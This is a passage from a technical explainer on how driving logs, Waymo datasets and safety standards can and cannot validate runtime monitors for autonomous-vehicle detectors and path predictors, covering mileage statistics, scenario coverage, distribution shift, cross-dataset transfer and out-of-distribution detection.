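| Fewer than 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles | 294 million | 20,500 |

The absence of a serious crash in a 14,000-mile log is almost no evidence of safe driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates. At that rate, an average human driver would have about a 95% chance of covering 14,000 miles without one.

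Waymo's own fleet gives a sense of what larger numbers can establish. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Over that distance, the human benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse, and Waymo's cars had about three. That is strong evidence of a difference. For deaths alone, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.8 deaths over the same distance, and there would be a 6% chance of none at all, so even a perfect record would fall just short of 95% confidence. (Waymo advises against using the national average, because crash rates differ so much from place to place.)

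Such comparisons also have to use the same unit on both sides, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that the 5.9 million crashes reported to US police in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company normally counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If it compared its rate with the 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse.

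### Selected segments and road frequencies

Waymo "mined" the 14,000 miles in the Motion Dataset "for interesting interactions", so a failure rate measured on them can be badly wrong as an estimate for ordinary driving. Suppose half the segments in a log contain a merge, but only 5% of similar stretches of ordinary driving do. If a monitor fails in 4% of segments with a merge and 0.2% of the others, its failure rate is 2.1% in the log but would be 0.39% on the road.

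A log can also make a monitor look better than it is, for example if the monitor fails mostly on quiet roads in fog and the log is full of busy junctions.

Researchers can correct for the selection if they know how common each type of situation is on the road. If type *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of ordinary driving and the monitor fails in a share *f*ᵢ of the log's segments of that type, the monitor's failure rate on the road is the sum of *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ over all types. This works only if the log includes every type that matters and its segments are typical of their type. Its merges, for example, can't be just the most difficult ones. The Motion Dataset paper describes the searches used to select segments, but the correction would also require the share of all driving that each search matched.

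Waymo's End-to-End Driving Dataset comes closer, because Xu and colleagues measured the share of miles that passed both their automatic and human selection, which was about 0.03%. If a plan monitor failed in 10% of the selected segments, multiplying the two figures would give about one failure per 33,000 miles, but that rate would count only failures in the selected situations. If the monitor also failed once in every 10,000 ordinary miles, which the dataset would not show, its true failure rate would be more than four times as high.

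Xu and colleagues also sorted the segments into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris, but their mileage count doesn't give each group's share. One group, "Spotlight", consists of hand-picked challenging scenes, so their probability of selection is unknown. The mileage count comes from one recent set of logs, which may differ from the driving that supplied the published segments.

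Engineers can still use a selected log to measure how a monitor behaves once a given situation has arisen. If the log contains 300 separate cut-ins and the monitor handles all of them, the bound on its failure rate in similar cut-ins is 1%. Engineers can separately estimate how often cut-ins happen from ordinary driving, without testing the monitor.

### Why false alarms are easier to measure

A log can show much more about false alarms than about missed alarms. A false alarm can happen at nearly any moment of ordinary driving, so 30 hours without one are enough to show that the rate is below one in ten hours. A monitor can miss an alarm only when the detector makes an error. To show that it catches at least 99% of dangerous errors, the monitor would have to catch 299 independent ones in a row. If the detector made such an error once in 100 hours, collecting that many would take about 30,000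 hours of driving, more than 5,000 times the amount with public 3D labels in the Perception Dataset.

Missed alarms also take much more work to find than false alarms. Reviewers can find false alarms in an unlabelled recording by checking only the moments when the monitor raised an alarm. To find missed alarms, they have to search the rest of the driving, which in practice means labelling the whole recording.

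This makes an ordinary, unselected log well suited to setting a limit on needless braking. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* includes a worked example of defining and validating an acceptable rate of false activations for automatic emergency braking. But a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass any such test, so a low false alarm rate doesn't show that a monitor works unless there is also evidence on missed alarms.

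### Measuring scenario coverage

All these calculations assume that future driving will be like the driving in the log. Engineers can check in several ways how much the log leaves out, but each way relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

The simplest way to check a dataset's coverage is with a checklist of weather, lighting, road types and objects. Abbaspour and colleagues give two examples of incomplete datasets, one with few images of nearby obstacles and one without night driving for a car that will drive at night. A checklist reveals such gaps quickly, but completing it shows that the dataset is adequate only if the list includes every condition that matters and one or two examples of each are enough.

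As engineers consider more conditions together, a log soon has too few examples of each combination. Five kinds of weather, three of lighting, four of road, four classes of object and three degrees of occlusion make 720 combinations. A log with 1,000 segments has fewer than 1.5 segments per combination on average. To show that a monitor fails in less than 1% of segments for every combination, engineers would need about 300 independent segments of each, or 216,000 in total. They would need far fewer if they required only that every pair of conditions, such as rain and night or night and cyclists, occur together somewhere in the log. This assumes that no failure requires three conditions at once, but a monitor might fail only when a cyclist is partly hidden by a van on a wet night.

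Engineers can measure how much of a scenario's variation a log covers by describing the scenario with numbers. For a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, these might be the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them, the brightness and how much of the pedestrian is visible. The engineers divide each number's range into intervals and count how many combinations the log contains. Ten intervals for each of the five numbers give 100,000 combinations, so 1,000 segments with one such encounter each could cover at most 1% of them.

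To draw conclusions about values between the tested ones, engineers have to assume that a monitor behaves similarly at neighbouring values. That is reasonable for braking distance, which changes smoothly with speed, but less safe for a neural network, or for a lidar check that may lose a low obstacle when it falls between two beams. Engineers also have to set the ranges to test, and a small log will rarely include the fastest pedestrian or the shortest gap. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing (ISO, 2022), includes annexes on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges, on dividing up the test space and on using constrained random tests to look for unknown critical scenarios.

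Good–Turing estimation is a statistical method that uses the kinds of situation seen only once in a log to estimate the chance that the next segment will show a new kind. Suppose researchers sort *N* segments into kinds of situation and find that *s* kinds occur exactly once. If they removed one segment at random, the chance that no other segment in the log was of its kind would be *s*/*N*. The chance that the next segment shows a new kind is therefore about the same. If 40 kinds occur exactly once in 1,000 segments, that chance is about 4%.

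This is the only one of the three methods that gives any information about situations nobody thought of, but it requires segments drawn independently from the roads where the car will drive. In a log selected for rare events, *s*/*N* reflects how the segments were chosen rather than what the car will encounter. The estimate also depends on how finely situations are sorted. Almost no pedestrian crossing will be new if all crossings count as the same kind, but almost every one will be if clothing and walking speed matter. The estimate doesn't measure danger, since the missing 4% could be harmless or could be the cases in which the monitor fails.

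A dataset with many rare scenes may not include the ones a particular car will meet. Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score scenes from several datasets for rarity from 0 to 100, and the rarest tenth of their own dataset averaged about 93. These scores are good evidence that the dataset contains unusual scenes, but they don't measure how well it covers a particular car's driving conditions. Researchers can't check which cities it includes, because the paper replaces their names with letters.

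### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), covers missed pedestrians and similar errors. These hazards arise when everything works as built but the system can't perceive its surroundings correctly, or its designers specified the wrong behaviour. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems as well as to self-driving cars.

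The standard treats known and unknown scenarios separately. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, explains that developers have to show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios, and that the likelihood of meeting further scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe is sufficiently low. A labelled log can help a good deal with the first demand but much less with the second, where the rule of three and the coverage estimates limit what it can show.

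Under ISO 21448, the developer sets the acceptance criterion, so no single accident rate applies to every vehicle. One of the standard's examples derives a reasonable level of risk from traffic statistics, such as one accident per *X* kilometres. A developer that chooses a criterion as strict as the human fatality rate then faces the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described. The 2022 edition added a clause requiring the developer to watch for problems in the field after release.

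ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the risks of AI in road vehicles more broadly, and its guidance on datasets matters most for driving logs. Abbaspour and colleagues list the dataset properties that developers should consider under the standard, including completeness, representativeness, traceability and independence. Putting neighbouring video frames into both the training and test sets violates independence, and so does taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather. Developers also have to maintain a dataset after release, as roads and vehicles change. In the framework that Abbaspour and colleagues build on the standard, this maintenance includes monitoring for distribution shift while the cars are driving.

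The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles. The developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, have the argument independently assessed, and define safety performance indicators that show whether the claims still hold on the road. For a safety monitor, one indicator might be the share of confirmed detector errors for which the monitor raised no alarm. If the safety case assumed 5% and the fleet recorded 15%, the developer would have to revise the argument even if no one had been hurt.

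### The part that logs can play in a safety case

Engineers can fairly object that nobody proposes to approve a car based on a driving log alone. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises this objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses only the miles a car has driven. Engineers would take many precautions when developing such a vehicle, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. The contributor warns that strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

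A log can rule out common flaws in a monitor much more easily than rare ones. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their monitor has a flaw that would show up in one segment out of 20. After 16 independent segments without a failure, that chance falls to about 5%, and after 1,000 it is practically zero. If the flaw would instead show up in only one segment out of 10,000, or about every 56 hours, 1,000 clean segments lower the chance only from 10% to 9.1%. Confidence about the rare flaw has to come from elsewhere, such as the proof that ground removal finds every obstacle above a certain height.

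Breaking a claim into parts also reduces the driving needed. If dangerous detector errors occur less than once per million miles and the monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of them, both fail together less than once per 100 million miles. Supporting the two claims separately takes about 3 million miles without a dangerous detector error, plus 300 such errors that the monitor catches every time, instead of 300 million miles without a joint failure. The combined confidence is only 90%, since either bound could be wrong. Such errors would be too rare to collect 300 on the road, so engineers would have to create most of them artificially.

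Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor catches errors equally well in the conditions that cause them. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that sets off a weakness. In one of its examples, harm occurs only if one such condition sends the car along a wrong path and another stops a camera from noticing that the driver isn't paying attention. If fog causes every dangerous detector error and also makes the monitor miss half of them, the two can fail together as often as once in 2 million miles, 50 times the calculated limit. A log with enough fog could reveal this dependence, but one recorded in clear weather would wrongly support the multiplication.

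Public logs can therefore provide evidence about false alarms, common errors in familiar conditions and whether a new version of a monitor does worse than the last. For the rarest failures, a company with a large fleet can run the monitor silently in its own cars and check whether it would have raised an alarm before each crash. The company wouldn't have to label all the driving, because the car's sensors record the crash. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, and at three million a week, 300 million miles would take about two years. The software would change many times before then, so the result would be an average over many versions, some no longer in use.

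## How monitors and the models they watch behave when conditions change

A fleet can expand beyond the areas covered by its test data even if its software doesn't change. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with a Waymo service. Waymo's Perception Dataset has recordings from only two of those areas, and its Motion Dataset from three. In the other cities, both a detector trained on the public data and a monitor trained to predict its errors would encounter unfamiliar streets. The detector may do worse there while the monitor still catches its mistakes, or the monitor may fail before the detector does.

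### How Waymo's service differs from its datasets

At least five things can change between a log and the road, and all five have changed or are changing for Waymo.

| What changes | Waymo's public datasets | Waymo's service in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View; Motion adds Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle | 14 metropolitan areas, 11 of them in neither dataset |
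| Weather and light | Day, night, dawn and dusk; sun and rain | The newest sensors are meant to allow extreme winter weather too |
| Sensors | Perception: 5 cameras, 5 lidars, no radar data | Newest system: 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars |
| Object types | 3D boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs | Anything that turns up on a road |
| Behaviour of others | Motion: traffic recorded by early 2021, selected for interactions | Ordinary present-day traffic |

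Waymo's driving locations have changed less than its number of cities suggests, because most of its cars still work in areas that the Motion Dataset includes. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, which together make up about 70% of the fleet. But these areas keep growing, and a log from one part of Los Angeles may provide little information about driving in Torrance. In late October 2026 Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five regions, including Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

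The sensors have changed more. Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which it first put on a new vehicle called the Ojai, has 17-megapixel cameras (Waymo, 2026), while the front images in the Perception Dataset have about 2.5 megapixels. Waymo (2024) reports that the new sensors have a range of up to 500 metres, while the public lidar data stop at 75. The company can also swap components to suit a location, for example by fitting different sensor-cleaning equipment in cold climates, so the sensors can differ between cities.

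Each kind of monitor would need different work before it could run on an Ojai. A geometric lidar check needs no retraining, but engineers would have to use the new beam spacing to recalculate the smallest obstacle it is certain to detect. They would probably have to rebuild from scratch any monitor that reads a detector's activations, because retraining the detector for the new sensors changes those activations. A monitor that checks driving rules could keep its rules, but its error allowance would no longer match the errors in the object list.

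ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that about 300 Ojais were in the commercial fleet in August, alongside the older Jaguars. All the Ojais were in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo could therefore use its own data to separate the effect of new sensors from the effect of a new city, for example by studying Ojais in San Francisco, a familiar city, and Jaguars in Nashville, a newer one.

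A change in object types can be hard to find because it may happen within a labelled class. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pedestrians wearing hats more often in one city, which a dataset's labels don't record. Its method crops the image around each object and uses models that handle both images and text to describe how one set of objects differs from another. An engineer could use it to compare the pedestrians in a log with those from a new city, then check whether the monitor does worse on people who fit the description.

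### What a shift does to a monitor

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) defines three types of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't. In label shift, the answers become more or less common, so *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x*|*y*) stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so *p*(*y*|*x*) changes but *p*(*x*) doesn't.

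When these definitions are applied to a safety monitor, *y* is whether the detector has made an error. Under pure label shift, errors become more common but look the same as before, so the monitor's recall and false alarm rate don't change, and a larger share of its alarms are correct. An update to the detector can cause concept shift. If the old version missed a pedestrian and the new one finds them, a monitor that reads camera images gets the same input but should no longer raise an alarm.

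Real shifts usually mix the three, so a test needs to measure the detector and the monitor separately. The residual hazard is (1 − *r*)*p*, where *p* is the detector's error rate and *r* is the monitor's recall. Suppose *p* is 10% and *r* is 80% in familiar conditions, which leaves 2% of frames with an uncaught error. In a new city, *p* rises to 30%. The uncaught share then rises to 6% if *r* stays at 80%, or to 15% if *r* falls to 50%. A study that reports only how much worse the detector became can't distinguish these two cases.

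### Splitting a log to make the test unfamiliar

The easiest way to create a shift in conditions is to split an existing log differently. Researchers reserve every segment of a certain kind for testing and train the model only on the rest, rather than choosing test segments at random.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, did this with about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's Motion Dataset. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation on familiar scenarios and 15% for the unfamiliar test, and held out the test scenarios by three rules:

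- **Background traffic.** People had marked which road users affected what the car did. The test set takes the 15% of scenarios with the most road users who had no effect, and deletes those road users.
- **Safety relevance.** The test set takes the 15% with the highest danger scores from the car's point of view, for example because several vehicles are about to cross its path.
- **Road layout.** Software turns each map into a network of connected roads and sorts the networks into ten groups. The test set takes the groups that stand out most clearly from the rest, which are mostly long, straight corridors.

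They then trained four models that predict where road users will go, ranging in size from AutoBot (1.5 million parameters) to MTR (27.2 million). Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the distance from the true end point to the nearest predicted one. The table shows how much this error grew from the familiar scenarios to the test. The last column shows a simple baseline that uses only the past path, without the map or other traffic.

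| Test scenarios | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | −0.7% | +1.3% | +0.9% | +0.2% | +1.2% |
| Background traffic | +27.4% | +23.2% | +21.3% | +21.3% | +12.3% |
| Safety relevance | +21.2% | +8.1% | +11.5% | +10.6% | +3.0% |
| Road layout | +36.6% | +17.5% | +8.0% | +7.6% | −4.6% |

With a random split, all four models look almost perfectly stable. Most published monitor tests use a random split or a split by segment, so their results may look stable for the same reason.

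Errors can grow because a test set is unfamiliar or because it is harder, and only unfamiliarity is a shift problem. The baseline column helps to separate the two causes. The held-out roads were slightly easier for the baseline, yet all four models did worse on them, which is good evidence that unfamiliar layouts caused the extra errors. The background-traffic result is less clear. The baseline never had road users as input, so deleting them can't have affected it. Its 12.3% rise in error must come from harder scenarios, which probably account for part of the other models' rise too.

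The safety-relevance test has a similar problem. Wayformer's error rose from 2.11 metres on the ordinary scenarios to 2.36 metres on the dangerous ones, but a version trained and tested on random splits had an error of 2.33 metres. Much of the 11.5% gap therefore arises because removing the dangerous scenarios made the comparison set easier. A fairer test would also train a model on a random mix and test it on the same dangerous scenarios.

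The danger shows up more clearly in collisions. In the safety-relevant scenarios, the share with a predicted path that came within 0.25 metres of another road user's true path rose by 21% to 45%, depending on the model. With random splits, the same measure changed by between −7% and +4%. AutoBot had the largest rise, from 2.2% to 3.2%, but still had the lowest rate of the four. A carmaker that chose the model with the smallest percentage drop would have rejected the one whose paths came closest to others least often. (Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so small differences between models may be chance.)

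A monitor that raises an alarm when predicted paths come too close would inherit these models' errors, although none of the models is itself a monitor and they started from labelled positions instead of sensor data. Researchers could also apply the three rules to monitors directly. For instance, Hoxha and colleagues used a random division of the same dataset for their rule-checking monitors. Splitting it by road layout would show how often those monitors certify unsafe moments as safe on roads with unfamiliar layouts.

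The Motion Dataset can't supply every shift this way, because recordings of paths generally don't include weather or time of day. Camera datasets can supply shifts in both. Xu prepared five training sets of 40,000 BDD100K images, with the number of night images rising from none to 20,000 in steps of 5,000, and a test set with only night images. Training a monitor on each of these sets would show how much night driving it needs to work at night.

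### Damaging the recordings

Researchers can also keep the same split and corrupt the sensor data. They can darken an image, add artificial snow, delete lidar points or shift the camera slightly relative to the lidar. The pedestrians stay where they were, so the original labels remain valid, and each corrupted frame can be compared with its original.

The best-known corrupted driving datasets, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, date from 2023. Tests on them covered 27 kinds of damage and 24 detectors. Detectors that used only cameras were very vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better. Both the results and the detectors are now old, and the tests measured only how far the detectors degraded. Comparable tests of monitors on Waymo or nuScenes recordings are scarce.

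A paired test could fill that gap with little extra work. For each frame, researchers would record whether the detector found everyone before and after the damage, and whether the monitor raised an alarm. They would calculate the monitor's recall under shift from the frames where damage made the detector miss someone, and its false alarm rate from those where the detector still found everyone. They need both measures because a monitor that reacts to the damage itself will raise many false alarms if the detector is robust, as one did on the foggy runway images of Dario and colleagues.

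Engineers can calculate part of the effect of changed conditions on a geometric lidar check without running a test. Removing every second beam roughly doubles the minimum height at which ground removal is certain to find an obstacle. For Waymo's top lidar, that height at 75 metres would rise from just under half a metre to just under a metre. Most adults would still be tall enough to be found with certainty, but a small child might not be.

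The value of artificially degraded data depends on how accurately it models the weather. Deleting lidar points at random imitates the loss of signal in rain, but it doesn't produce the spray behind a car on a wet road, which caused some of the false detections that Buerkle and colleagues found in real recordings. Xu warns that image generators used to turn day into night can introduce semantically wrong content. If a generator erases a dim pedestrian, the label stays in place, and the test records a miss caused by the generator rather than by darkness.

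### Moving a monitor to another dataset

The third method is to train on one dataset and test on another, which introduces real differences in place, camera, weather and traffic all at once. The labelling rules also differ. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that a detector can give a sensible answer and still score lower because the second dataset divides objects into different classes. For example, KITTI has a class for cyclists, while BDD100K labels the rider and the bicycle separately.

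Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2021), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, limited this problem by using only cars and people. Their study is one of very few to measure the detector and an activation-based monitor separately after a move. They trained a Faster R-CNN camera detector on KITTI or BDD100K, then trained a monitor on the detector's mistakes in other images from the same dataset. The monitor takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in one layer, much as TRIM does. It predicts whether the detector's mean average precision on a frame will drop below a set level. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes.

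Other researchers later reran the method with the same type of detector. The table shows both studies' results for the larger version of the detector.

| Trained on | Tested on | Detector's precision score | Monitor's AUROC, Rahman and colleagues | Monitor's AUROC, later rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.377 | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.499 | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.182 | 0.825 | 0.657 |
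| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.259 | 0.587 | 0.585 |

In the original study, the monitor degraded more under the dataset change that hurt the detector less, so measuring only the detectors would have been misleading. The detector trained on KITTI scored 64% lower on BDD100K than one trained on BDD100K, but its monitor ranked good and bad frames about as well as before. The detector trained on BDD100K scored only 31% lower on KITTI than one trained on KITTI, yet its monitor was barely better than chance.

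The rerun closely matches three of the four AUROCs but contradicts the fourth. The two studies defined a bad frame differently, and perhaps also differed in whether they transferred the detector along with the monitor. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. With another detector, YOLOv8, the rerun's pattern was reversed: the AUROC was 0.673 from BDD100K to KITTI and 0.525 the other way. These results therefore don't justify concluding that monitors transfer well from a small dataset to a larger one.

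Other scores in the original study make the monitor look better than it was after the move from BDD100K to KITTI. Rahman and colleagues report that it caught 81.4% of the bad frames on KITTI, compared with 52.4% on BDD100K, and conclude that the alarms become more useful when the detector does worse. But they give no false alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.587, a monitor that catches 81.4% of bad frames must also flag at least 28% of the good ones, or at least 64% if its ROC curve has the usual bowed shape.

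The area under the precision–recall curve is even more misleading here. It was 0.822 for that monitor under the new conditions, higher than for any monitor tested under the original conditions. A monitor with random scores gets a value about equal to the share of bad frames, and bad frames had become very common. Even the average confidence of the detections, which was close to chance by AUROC, reached 0.786.

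A simple signal can also work well on one dataset and fail on another. Rahman and colleagues expected the detector to struggle in crowded scenes, so they tried the number of detections as a warning sign. On KITTI it had an AUROC of 0.110, which means the detector tended to do worse in frames with few detections. If reversed, the count would have scored 0.890, above the trained monitor's 0.846, so the monitor added nothing over counting boxes when both the training and test data came from KITTI. After the move to BDD100K, the count scored 0.497, about the same as chance, while the trained monitor scored 0.825.

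Moving a monitor to a different dataset affects its threshold more than its rankings. The later rerun included three other monitors that use the detector's internals or its outputs at several layers, and most had an AUROC near or below 0.5 after the move. At their set thresholds, some raised an alarm on practically every frame and so missed no errors. One monitor missed 99.9% of errors when moved from BDD100K to KITTI, a failure that its AUROC of 0.78 on BDD100K did not predict.

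Newer monitors haven't been tested this way. Keser and Knoll say their results on BDD100K confirm that their approach "generalizes beyond KITTI", but they trained a new monitor for each dataset, so the results show that the training method works on both datasets, not that a monitor trained on one works on the other. The two monitors also learned to rely on different layers, which suggests that one trained on KITTI would give too much weight to the wrong layer on BDD100K. Yatbaz and colleagues leave tests of TRIM on other datasets and detectors to future work.

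The results are too few and too contradictory for a carmaker to predict a monitor's recall in a new city from its recall in an old one. But the carmaker can estimate the new recall to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, from a modest sample of about 100 independent detector errors in the new city. If the detector makes a relevant error in one segment out of ten, that means labelling about 1,000 segments, roughly the number with public 3D labels in the Perception Dataset.

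### Two cases from the road

Waymo's own service has run into conditions that its software handled badly. The two cases below show what kinds of change a log can leave out. They concern the whole driving system, including its planning and remote support, so they don't show how well any separate monitor works.

In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further cases after Waymo updated the software. The cars drove around the buses without hitting them, so the software had probably detected the buses as vehicles. If so, a monitor for missed objects would not have raised an alarm. A rule about stopped school buses could have caught the mistake, but only if the system recognised school buses and their flashing lights. The 3D boxes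 in the Perception Dataset label buses, cars and trucks as one class, so researchers can't use them to test such a rule.

The other case involved a situation the software could usually handle. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

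Individual traffic lights had gone dark before, but thousands going dark at once was new. Separate 20-second segments can't reveal that kind of failure, however many there are, because each contains one car with one problem. A monitor that sends its alarms to a remote worker could fail in the same way. If 1,200 cars each raise a false alarm once in ten hours, the remote team gets two a minute. If smoke or a power cut raises the rate to one every ten minutes in every car, the team gets 120 a minute, including any real alarms.

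## Detecting a shift and correcting the guarantee for it

A robotaxi company entering a new city can't label all its new recordings first. It needs software that detects when conditions no longer match those in the log, and a way to correct any safety bound it calibrated on that log.

### Scores for a single moment

The simplest approach measures how far a new input lies from the training data. A neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers called features, **z**. Engineers compute the mean of the training features, **μ**, and their covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, gives the formula for a common measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

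*D* = √((**z** − **μ**)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**))

With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If training images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 130 has a distance of 3. With several features, *D* also uses their covariance, so it is large for unusual combinations, such as glaring headlights in a bright image, even if each value is common on its own.

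*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) uses gradients to monitor software that predicts where other vehicles will go. The software can't compute its error straight away because the future hasn't happened yet, so the method adds a small network that predicts the second half of a vehicle's observed past from the first half. The car has already observed the second half, so it can check this prediction immediately. The method then computes the gradient of the prediction loss, which measures how much the loss changes when the network's internal values change slightly. A large gradient suggests that the network would need a large adjustment to fit what it has just observed.

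The score was tested on Shifts, a set of ten-second driving scenes from Russia, Israel and the United States, and on Argoverse, with certain manoeuvres removed from the training data.

| Data | What was new in the test | AUROC, gradient score | AUROC, best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Other cities; rain, sleet and snow | 0.710 | 0.568 |
| Argoverse | Right turns | 0.713 | 0.610 |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 0.703 | 0.552 |
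| Argoverse | Top speeds above the training median | 0.792 | 0.708 |

On Shifts, the prediction loss itself had an AUROC of only 0.510, so nearly all of the detection performance came from using the gradient. The Argoverse results are less convincing because they varied more between runs and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had shorter gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. Whatever the cause, an engineer has to decide in advance whether high or low scores should trigger the alarm, and an alarm set for high scores would miss a shift of this kind.

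An AUROC of 0.71 is also weak for judging a single scene. TRIM, with about the same AUROC, raised an alarm on three quarters of the error-free frames at 95% recall. But averaging such a weak score over thousands of scenes could still show clearly that conditions have changed.

### Comparing weeks and regions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, compared whole periods of road testing using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. They trained a classifier to tell which set a driving scenario came from. If the sets are alike, the classifier is right only about half the time. If its accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance between the sets is at least 2(*a* − ½). A distance of 0.33 means that the share of some type of scenario differs by 33 percentage points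 between the two sets.

The driving software stayed the same throughout. Between different weeks in one region, the classifier's accuracy was 53.3%, a distance of 0.067. Between different regions in the same week, it was 66.5%, a distance of 0.33. Changing the region altered the detectable mix of scenarios about five times as much as changing the week.

The classifier's accuracy is more informative than a significance test, which doesn't show how large a shift is. Xu treats a *p*-value below 0.05 as evidence of a shift between mixes of day and night images. But when Lu and colleagues artificially created a mild and a severe shift, both had a *p*-value of 0.012, while the classifier's accuracy was 53.1% for the mild shift and 64.9% for the severe one.

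They also looked for groups of similar scenarios that were more common in one week than in the other. They found more U-turns after a change of test route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. Such groups make it possible to re-weight one week's results to match another's. If a group made up 10% of the first week's scenarios and 15% of the second's, each of its first-week results counts 1.5 times.

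After re-weighting, the first week's rate of uncomfortable driving had relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50% against the rates in two later weeks. That is accurate enough to help a company compare two software versions that drove in different weeks. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because uncomfortable driving is far more common than dangerous errors, and a group with no recorded failures still has none after re-weighting. The test also covered only the small shift between weeks. The procedure stops without re-weighting if the two sets differ too broadly, which could easily happen with a new city. The procedure also depends on how the software summarises each scenario. It found groups that differed when the summary had 64 numbers, but none when it had 128.

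Two-sample tests need a lot of data. Lu and colleagues typically tested their classifier on about 20,000 scenarios, and even then 51% was the lowest accuracy they could reliably distinguish from chance. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing a fleet's data each week than to detecting that a single car has just driven into fog.

### Adding up errors over time

A path predictor's errors become visible a few seconds later, once the other vehicles have moved. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use these errors to detect a shift. One large error means little, because in all three datasets they studied, errors switched back and forth between a low level in routine traffic and a high level in complicated traffic. Their monitor therefore compares each short block of errors with the pattern in familiar driving.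 If *D*ₖ is the difference for block *k*, the monitor keeps a running total:

*W*ₖ = max(0, *W*ₖ₋₁ + *D*ₖ − *ζ*)

The constant *ζ* allows for ordinary variation. Suppose *ζ* is 0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 0.5. Differences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 give totals of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, so the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth block.

On nuScenes, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the best method that judged each moment separately. When set to catch 95% of the shifts, it had a false alarm rate of 31%, compared with 65% for that method. But it can react only after several predictions have gone wrong, and it covers only the road users that the car is tracking. A pedestrian the detector missed has no predicted path, so the monitor has no error to add to its total.

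### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

Most of these methods measure change, whether or not the change does any harm. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how change and harm can differ, using a very simple predictor on nuScenes data. The predictor assumes that every vehicle keeps its present speed and heading for six seconds. In Boston, 90% of its errors were below 23.9 metres, and in Singapore 90% were below 23.7 metres. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs could easily raise an alarm in Singapore, where people drive on the left, even though this predictor did no worse there. The same figure was 20.2 metres for vehicles going straight and 29.7 metres for vehicles turning. Turning vehicles are common in any city, so a route with more junctions could make the predictor much worse without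 looking unusual.

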